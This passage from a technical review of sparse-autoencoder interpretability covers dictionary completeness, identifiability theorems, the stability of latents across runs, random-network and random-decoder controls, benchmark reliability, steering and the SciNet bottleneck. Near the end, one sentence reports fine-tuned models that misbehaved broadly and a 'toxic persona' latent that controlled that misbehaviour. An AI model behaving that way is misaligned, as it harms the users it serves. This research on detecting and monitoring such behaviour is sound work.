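To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call *stitching*. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 mostly lowered the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below that cutoff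 when compared with the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Adding all the new latents reduced the error by almost 10 per cent.

That result shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it isn't evidence against a canonical set, because nobody would expect 768 latents to contain every concept in a language model. The test of atomicity poses more of a challenge to a canonical set. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, to reconstruct the 49,152 columns of a large dictionary from 2,304 directions, with about four active per column. The column for an Albert Einstein latent broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

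Given only descriptions of the parts in a latent's decomposition, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the columns. Being able to write a column as a sum of parts also does not show that the network itself represents Einstein by combining those parts.

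Leask and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of coloured shapes, where combined latents lower L0. They conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing one to suit the task. When they classified texts with the best single latent, the size that worked best varied by dataset.

### When only one dictionary fits

A theory in which the network does have basic features must explain why dictionaries disagree about them. Peng and colleagues offer such a theory, which builds on *identifiability theorems*. These theorems give conditions under which only one set of features can account for the data. Older ones compared dictionaries with the same number of latents and the same number active at once, but Peng and colleagues let both numbers vary.

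Let f(x) be the activation on input x, and suppose that

f(x) = Az(x),

where A has M columns of length 1, and z(x) has no negative entries and at most K nonzero ones. Suppose also that, for some fixed γ above zero, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This second assumption ensures that two different codes never produce the same activation, because the difference between two codes has at most 2K nonzero entries and A cannot send it to zero.

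Suppose a competing dictionary has m latents, at most k of them active, meets the same kind of condition, and reproduces every activation exactly. Theorem 1 implies that, if the features are rich enough, a competitor with m = M and k = K must be the original dictionary in a different order. The theorem also includes the two limits from the start of the report: k can never be below K, and k must be at least 2K if m is below M. It does not rule out dictionaries with more than M latents and k of at least K, so a researcher who chooses too large an m can get extra latents even if the atomic features exist.

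Features are *K-rich* if, for every group of K features, no finite collection of subspaces with fewer than K dimensions contains all the codes that use only those features. When K is 2, the codes for each pair of features lie in a plane, and no finite number of lines through the origin covers them.

The attribute dictionary for the coloured shapes fails this condition because the only code that uses just "red" and "square" is (1, 1), which one line covers. The "red square" latent uses that line. Allowing ten strengths for each attribute would not help, because they give only 63 different ratios of red to square, which 63 lines would cover. Strictly, no finite set of inputs is rich when K is 2 or more, because one line through each code covers all the codes. The theorem therefore describes an ideal network with an unlimited variety of inputs.

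For one group of K features, the competing dictionary covers the activations with a finite number of subspaces, one for each set of k columns. The proof uses richness to show that one of these subspaces must contain the group's whole K-dimensional space, rather than several each covering part of the activations. So k is at least K, and if k equals K, the two spaces are identical. Two groups that have exactly one feature in common then have spaces that meet in a single line, and both dictionaries must have a column along that line. Repeating this for every feature recovers the whole dictionary. A separate counting argument covers competitors with fewer than M latents.

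None of this shows that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues concede that, because real dictionaries vary so much, such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the linear view it depends on.

### Which features a small dictionary recovers

Real dictionaries do not meet the terms of Theorem 1. They have some reconstruction error, and nobody knows M or K. Peng and colleagues' second result, the *recovery principle*, covers dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary of m latents recovers every feature for which

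pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that some latent points in nearly the feature's direction, and that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs.

A dictionary with m latents must leave out some features, and the total T(m) indicates how much error those omissions cause. Missing a feature much more common than T(m) would add more error than a well-trained dictionary has. The proof requires the active count to equal K and the error to be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also requires that every feature sometimes occur without each of the others and that feature strengths vary smoothly.

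The theorem guarantees few features. If frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², where i is a feature's rank, the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. The total frequency of all features beyond the m most common is then proportional to about 1/m, and the theorem guarantees the first √(m/C) features, where C is a constant. With C = 1, that is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. The true constant could be much larger, which would make these numbers smaller. If frequencies fall more slowly than 1/i, the theorem gives no guarantee. In simulations with known features, trained dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

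Still, the principle makes predictions that many researchers would not have expected. Latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries for two different collections of text should have the same latents for features common in both. A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies and predicts that large enough dictionaries will contain latents for both a general concept and its special cases.

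### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two *embedding models*, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK dictionaries at nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They raised k from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

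For the first prediction, they counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a latent whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with new random seeds.

| Dictionary size | k | Gemini: match under a new seed | Gemini: persist in all larger sizes | Nemotron: persist in all larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
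| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents reappeared in all five larger dictionaries. That is far more than feature splitting alone would suggest, but persistence was highest at this size among the three shown here. At 32,768 latents, fewer than half of the directions persisted, even though they needed counterparts in only two larger dictionaries. Differences between random seeds explain much of that loss, because only 54.5 per cent of the Gemini directions had a match even in a second dictionary of the same size.

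The rise in k with dictionary size could have influenced the comparison, so Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller dictionaries with k = 128. Persistence at 4,096 then fell to 58.7 per cent for Gemini and 63.6 per cent for Nemotron. Much of the effect remains, but the figure depends on the choice of L0.

The matching threshold needs more caution, because a cosine of 0.7 is loose enough to match a combination with one of its parts. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and the "red square" column has a cosine of 0.71 with the "red" column. All six attribute latents would therefore have counterparts in the combination dictionary, and a one-to-one matching would count every attribute as having persisted, although none had. The threshold does rule out accidental matches in this setting, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

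Comparing when latents fire is a better check. If the nine objects are equally common, the activations of "red" and "red square" have a correlation of only 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject the pair. By this measure, Peng and colleagues found that 59.7 per cent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096. Both figures are majorities, though lower than those for directions.

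For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One was the full collection, two came from splitting part of it into datasets that use Wikipedia and datasets that do not, and two came from splitting the same part at random. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of collections, or 25 to 57 per cent when matches were counted only if neither latent had another possible partner. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15 per cent of directions matched, and the median was 1 per cent. This is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because principal components with similar variances can rotate when the data change slightly. The two embedding models also agreed to some extent. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest dictionaries, or 8 per cent, had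 a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7.

### The return of lost parent features

The third test used categories with known answers: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the latent that identified it best on half of the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, 65,536 or 131,072. For the geographical test, the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" because no dictionary could reliably identify a city's continent from its name alone.

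Some general latents disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back at larger ones. With 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on at least 88 per cent of the test words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the best one fired on only 24 to 39 per cent of them, because more specific latents had absorbed the general direction. With 131,072 latents, the best one fired on at least 93 per cent.

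Peng and colleagues explain this with *molecules*, latents whose columns mix several atomic directions. Suppose that "pet" always occurs with either "cat" or "dog". If the dictionary has only one latent, the best column is a mixture of all three directions, and it fires on every pet. With two latents, the best columns are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither fires on every pet. With three, the dictionary can keep "pet", "cat" and "dog" separate, but only if two latents can be active at once, so a third latent does not help when k is 1.

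The experiment does not separate the effect of dictionary size from that of L0. The dictionary that lost the general latent had k = 32, and the one that regained it had k = 128. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They accept that feature splitting may come mainly from setting L0 too low, so the return of the lost latents is better evidence about L0 than about dictionary size.

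This also helps reconcile the theory with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a general latent and a special case of it. Dorrell's result concerns the L1 penalty, under which each extra activation adds to the loss. Peng and colleagues' theorem instead allows up to K active latents, and using all K adds nothing to the loss. Their theorem also guarantees only that the latents fire on the right inputs, so the "dog" column may still contain a negative amount of "pet", which a higher value of the "pet" latent offsets.

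Molecules could also explain the Einstein example. If the dictionary was too sparse, its latents would be mixtures, and a meta-SAE could split them even if atomic features existed. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. But if every failure can be attributed to the wrong L0, the theory is hard to refute unless researchers can determine the right L0 independently. Also, because nobody knows C, the theory predicts only that "many" latents will persist, without specifying whether 30 or 70 per cent would be too few.

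The two sets of studies also examined different representations. Paulo and Belrose, and Leask and colleagues, studied the layers of language models, which produce an activation for every token. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which summarise a whole text, so their vectors may depend more on its subject and less on grammar or punctuation. Peng and colleagues name the internal layers of language models as the natural next test.

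### Common and rare latents

Much of the disagreement disappears when common and rare latents are considered separately. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 that occurs on a fraction p of inputs adds p to the average squared error. Omitting a feature that occurs on 1 input in 200 therefore adds 500 times as much error as omitting one that occurs on 1 in 100,000. Almost any run will find the more common feature. If thousands of features are about as rare as the other one and the dictionary has room for only some of them, which ones get a latent can depend on the seed, with little effect on the loss.

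In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds, and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing in another run. The average was about 75 per cent, but few latents were near it, since many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. They called a latent stable if it was present in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it was present in at most 5 per cent. Stable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent.

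Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. To compare the two groups' effects fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

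The Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries showed a similar link with frequency. At sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. But frequency is not the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched latents that fired more often than many shared ones.

A rough calculation shows how large the unstable group could be. Suppose that a share c of latents appears in every run and that each of the others appears in any other given run with probability q. To match the Pythia results, c + (1 − c)q must equal 0.42 and (1 − c)(1 − q)⁸ must equal 0.35, so c is about 0.38 and q is about 0.07. If the unstable latents represent equally rare features, and each run has room for only 20,000 of them, there would have to be about 290,000 such features.

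A latent can also fail to reappear because the same information has several equally good descriptions. For example, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct a circular concept, and they work equally well if all three are rotated by 60 degrees. If one run learns the original set and another learns the rotated set, each direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbour in the other set. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no match, although both runs have found the same plane.

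Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that different training runs can find the same subspace without finding the same individual features. In GPT-2, unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than stable ones, and dictionaries with different seeds placed them in much the same part. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another. In synthetic data, training also recovered the right subspace but not the individual features in it. However, the subspace in GPT-2 is large, with an effective dimension of about 59 to 65 per cent of the full 768, so finding the same subspace narrows down the possible concepts much less than finding the same latents would.

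### Training for stability

Researchers have tried several ways to make runs agree. In 2025, Fel et al. proposed *archetypal SAEs* for vision models, which tie the dictionary's columns to archetypes, reference points derived from the data. Because the data are the same in every run, the seed has less influence on where the columns end up. Other researchers have trained two dictionaries together and forced them to align, combined the latents of several runs, or assigned latents to groups with set firing frequencies. Wang et al. gave the latents a nested order like that of a Matryoshka autoencoder. Cho et al. reported better agreement after training on text that the language model itself had generated.

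Stability is weaker evidence for atomic features when a constraint produces it. Principal component analysis has no seed and always gives the same directions on the same data, yet in Peng and colleagues' test few of its directions reappeared when the dataset changed. Columns tied to the data could have the same weakness, so methods that use them need testing on different datasets as well as different seeds. Good performance cannot replace this testing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

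Gerasimov and colleagues used their measurements to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on standard interpretability tests. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did much worse. The further training also moved some of the stable latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and are not just random artifacts.

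## Whether a sparse dictionary describes the network or only its data

A latent that reappears in every training run may describe the data rather than the network. Few texts are about tennis, and those that are share many words, so "tennis" is a sparse property of text. Activations that preserve most of the input will contain traces of it, and an SAE can learn a "tennis" latent from those traces even if no later layer uses them. Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by randomising the network or the dictionary, measuring how much worse the network performs on reconstructed activations, and comparing latents with simpler tools on practical tasks.

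### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with four altered versions.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
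| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Control | The input vectors: a token gets new random numbers each time it appears, while the trained weights stay |

They then measured how readable the latents were. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts on which it fired. The model then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent had fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

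For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider for the smallest model. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions did not clearly separate the cases either.

Heap and colleagues did find one measurement that separated the trained networks from the randomised ones, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. This entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that divides its activation equally among eight. It rose with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones. Latents from the randomised networks tended to fire on a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many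 different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

A random network can produce readable latents by preserving sparse structure already in its input. Suppose the input to a layer has a sparse code, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same code z and a new dictionary WD. Words are sparse in text, so the network passes on a sparse code that it did not learn. In small simulations, a random two-layer network also made its inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely, even when they were unstructured noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

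A dictionary for a random network may therefore accurately describe that network, which carries word identities from layer to layer. The experiment shows that a high description score is not evidence of a learned concept. It does not show that SAEs find only single words in trained networks, and the entropy results suggest that they find more than that.

Random networks score much lower when the test measures something a network can only acquire through training. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Karvonen et al. (2024) on a transformer trained on chess moves, where the position of every piece is known.

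| Source of the prediction | Coverage of board properties by single latents or probes | Reconstruction of the board |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries clearly captured learned information, though much less than the probes found. Heap and colleagues caution that chess differs from language, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the data.

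*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a clear difference, using individual dimensions of the activations instead of an SAE. None of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold for discovery in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. Whether a random network looks readable thus depends on the method. Agreement between training runs can also help distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries for a random GPT-2 could reach high description scores but did not reproduce their latents across seeds.

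### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network and restricts what the dictionary can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, noticed that a JumpReLU dictionary explained 80 per cent of the variance after only 5 per cent of its training, when most columns were still close to their random starting directions. The final figure was 86 per cent. They therefore built three restricted dictionaries:

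- The *frozen decoder* has random columns that never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* has columns that can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder directions, while the thresholds and the decoder train.

They tested these on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents. For BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, the average results over three seeds were:

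| Score | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Classification with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Classification with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for the language spoken there should remain French. In a separate test of descriptions, soft-frozen latents scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90.

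Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs holds only if one picks the best baseline for each score, since the frozen decoder comes closest on classification and the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent classification and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

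The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A column of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to it, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. That allows a lot of learning, since random directions in a space this large have cosines near 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a column has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 1 with any given feature, but a partial match may be enough for these tests.

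The stricter version sets a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the free component to 0.31. Even so, the score for one-latent classification fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores evidently depend little on how far the columns have moved. However, both decoder baselines still train the encoder, so they learn when each latent fires even where they don't learn its direction.

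Part of the problem lies in the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, on one fixed Gemma dictionary. For one-latent classification, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least about 0.035. The gap of 0.029 between the trained dictionary and the frozen decoder is below that threshold, although averaging over three seeds makes that comparison somewhat more precise. Two other scores measure whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. Both got worse during training when the test removed 500 latents. The most reliable alternative was a classification test with 113 datasets instead of 5.

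Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on synthetic data whose true features were known. They generated the data from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each dictionary the correct size and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, whereas TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct data well from mostly wrong directions, even with the correct L0. TopK did not show the same advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions again scored close to the trained one.

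Some tasks do distinguish a random decoder from a trained one. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Makelov et al. (2025) tested whether editing a few latents could change the model's answer in the same way as copying activations from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues reported that a frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries.

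On other tasks, the trained latents do no better than random directions. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a dictionary to detect whether supervised fine-tuning had changed a model by more than a new random seed would. The trained SAE gave a difference of 15.9 standard deviations, and a dictionary of random directions gave 16.4. Although the control used only one random dictionary, it shows that the detection does not depend on the SAE having found real features.

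### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a readable dictionary may omit information that the network needs. To measure the loss in practical terms, Gao and colleagues used *pretraining compute recovered*, which they calculated as follows:

1. Replace the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, run the rest of the network and measure its error in predicting text.
2. From the known relation between training compute and error, find how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same error.
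3. Divide this by the compute that went into training the original model.

When the output of a 2024 SAE with 16 million latents replaced the activations it reconstructed in one layer of GPT-4, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

This metric is much stricter than the usual one, *loss recovered*, which compares the increase in prediction error from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the layer's activations to zero. Suppose that a model's error is 2.0 and is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A model with a tenth of the compute then has an error of 2.0 × 10^0.05, or about 2.24, so a dictionary whose reconstruction gives that error scores 10 per cent on the stricter metric. If setting the activations to zero raises the error to 12, the same dictionary's loss recovered is (12 − 2.24) ÷ (12 − 2), or about 98 per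 cent.

Neither percentage measures a share of the network's concepts. Large models need a great deal of extra compute for a small improvement in prediction, so a slight error in the reconstruction lowers prediction to the level of a model trained with much less compute. But the last small improvements may reflect rare knowledge and difficult reasoning, and a dictionary that loses them is a poor basis for a complete inventory of concepts.

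Engels et al. (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that missing features, which a larger dictionary would supply, explain only part of the residual, x − x̂. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the residual and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its length. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly left large residuals on the same passages. The part of the residual that a linear function could not predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, so adding latents may never remove it, yet it still accounted for a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions.

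A small residual can also affect the model's output more than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee et al. that split the activation vector for a concept into two parts. One part was a sparse combination of directions to which the model's output was especially sensitive, and it held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping this part for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remaining part was swapped. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. It shows that a reconstruction with 90 per cent of the variance could in principle miss most of what drives an answer, although it did not test what an SAE's residual contains.

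### Training on the network's output

An ordinary SAE, trained to minimize squared error, can favor high-variance directions that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation is f₁ + 10f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and the later layers ignore f₂. Leaving out f₂ adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out f₁ adds only 1, so the SAE will represent f₂ first even though only f₁ affects the output. One remedy is to train the dictionary on what the network does with the reconstruction.

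*End-to-end training* replaces the reconstruction error with the difference between the network's original output and its output after the substitution. The objective is

KL(p, p̂) + λ‖z‖₁,

where p and p̂ are the two sets of probabilities for the next token, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they are identical. Omitting f₂ now adds nothing to the loss.

The 2024 paper that introduced this method for SAEs, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reports a real case of this kind in GPT-2 small. At one layer, the direction with the most variance had no measurable effect on the output after the first token. According to Shi and colleagues, the ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for that direction and the end-to-end one used two. For the same damage to the model's predictions, the end-to-end dictionaries also needed fewer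 active latents per input and fewer latents in total, with no loss of interpretability. Lower L0 usually comes with a larger dictionary, but the end-to-end method can reduce both because it doesn't have to describe everything in the activations.

End-to-end training takes more computation because every training step has to run the later layers. A reconstruction can also give the right output through different computations in those layers, so the paper included a second version that keeps later activations close to their original values. Neither version determines which concepts are basic. For the coloured shapes, "red" plus "square" and a single "red square" latent give the same reconstructions and therefore the same outputs, so the L1 penalty still favours the combined latent.

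### Latents as practical tools

A dictionary that contained the network's own concepts should be useful for finding and changing them. For finding them, the natural alternative is a linear probe trained on labelled activations. An SAE computes its latents from the same activations, so a classifier that uses latents cannot have more information than a probe. Latents could still help when labels are scarce or unreliable, because choosing among a few meaningful candidates makes a classifier less likely to fit noise.

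Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested these conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all four, logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average than classifiers that used latents. Latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the result. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

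The early results for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations, were no better. Wu et al. (2025) introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow an instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes it 0. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model did best.

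Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were largely to blame. AxBench labeled latents with descriptions written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches among latents that passed a test of their effect on the output, and chose a steering strength for each. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but remained behind prompting. Dictionaries with high and low L0 both worked, so extreme sparsity may not be necessary for steering.

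This result only partly defends SAEs. The procedure uses human labels, which removes one of the main attractions of an SAE, and it considers only concepts for which a good latent was found. It shows that a dictionary contains some effective controls, but not that it has one for every concept a person might name. Jørgensen and Hansen also added the reconstruction error back after each edit, as is common in steering, so the model never ran on the dictionary's reconstruction alone.

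SAEs do better against other methods that need no labels. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, latents classified better with few units than neurons, principal components and raw activation channels did, and had more accurate descriptions. Makelov found in 2024 that, on the task with Mary and John, SAE latents could steer the model as well as features built from labels could.

Sparse dictionaries are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Wang et al. (2025), for example, studied models that misbehaved in many areas after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. By comparing latents before and after fine-tuning, they found one for a "toxic persona" that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They could not have discovered the concept with a probe, because they would first have had to suspect it and label examples of it. Once researchers know the concept, they can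 collect those examples and train an ordinary probe to monitor it.

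## Networks built to use few internal variables

A dictionary fitted after training can only describe the variables that a network already uses. Researchers can also constrain the network itself to solve its task with few variables, a short description, or few active parts. The network's own variables then serve as the description. But each constraint limits only one quantity, and training does not always reduce that quantity.

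### A bottleneck of a few variables

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet to find the variables that describe a physical system. An encoder condenses a set of observations into a few numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to answer a question about the system. The decoder never receives the observations, so the numbers must contain all the information it needs about them.

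In their definition, a set of variables is a *minimal* representation if it meets three conditions:

- *Sufficient.* A smooth decoder can answer every question correctly from the variables.
- *Uncorrelated.* The variables are statistically independent across the data.
- *Smallest.* No other set that meets the first two conditions has fewer variables.

Smoothness is necessary because a single real number has unlimited digits, so it can encode several other numbers. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 can be interleaved as 0.1324. Without the smoothness condition, one variable would always be enough. Iten and colleagues prove that under this condition, if the answers depend on n degrees of freedom, the bottleneck needs at least n variables, because a smooth function of fewer variables can produce only a set of answers with zero n-dimensional volume.

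Training approximates this definition with a penalty. For each variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from that distribution. The loss adds to the squared error of the answer

β × ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A variable that always has μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 carries information and adds about 2.3β, so training uses a variable only if it reduces the error enough.

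In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum over five seconds and had to predict its position at times up to ten seconds. Only the spring constant and the damping factor varied between simulations, but the bottleneck had three variables. After training, the typical prediction error was below 2 per cent of the pendulum's initial amplitude. One variable tracked the damping factor almost linearly, another tracked the spring constant, and the third, which was not needed, stayed nearly constant.

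For quantum systems, Iten and colleagues varied the width of the bottleneck instead. The prediction error stopped falling at two variables for one qubit (the basic unit of quantum information) and at six for two qubits, the same numbers that quantum theory gives.

SciNet met its stated goal in these simulations, but the definition counts continuous variables, not concepts. The nine coloured shapes are nine isolated points, and a smooth curve can pass through all of them, so one variable with nine values is enough to represent them. A reader would have to learn a separate meaning for each value.

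### Why independence does not determine the variables

Giving a network the right number of variables may not determine which ones it learns. In another test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict later directions. It had two variables, each of which could change only by a fixed amount per time step. It learned combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, even though the data contained only angles seen from Earth. But if two angles change at a constant rate, so do their sum and difference, so the constraint cannot distinguish the two angles from such combinations.

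Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general version of this problem. A *disentangled* representation has a separate variable for each factor that varies in the data, such as an object's colour or position. Suppose that two or more independent factors z generate the data. The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f mix the factors completely while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, so are

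(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Either pair could have generated the same data, so a method that has only the data cannot determine which one did. Unsupervised disentanglement therefore needs further assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem does not rule out success on a particular dataset, and SciNet separated the pendulum's two parameters. Something besides independence, such as the form of the encoder's noise, must have favoured them.

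Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. They trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. Each method added a penalty to the kind of noisy bottleneck that SciNet uses. The random seed and the penalty strength affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels, and they did not find that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

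Stronger penalties made the noisy values that the decoder received less correlated. But for most methods, they also had the unintended effect of making the encoder's means more correlated, and researchers usually use those means as the representation.

Sparsity is one assumption that can identify the original factors when independence cannot. If only one factor is usually nonzero, the sum and difference above are usually both nonzero, so a sparsity penalty is lower for the original factors. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for dictionaries depends on a similar assumption.

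### Evolving networks with short descriptions

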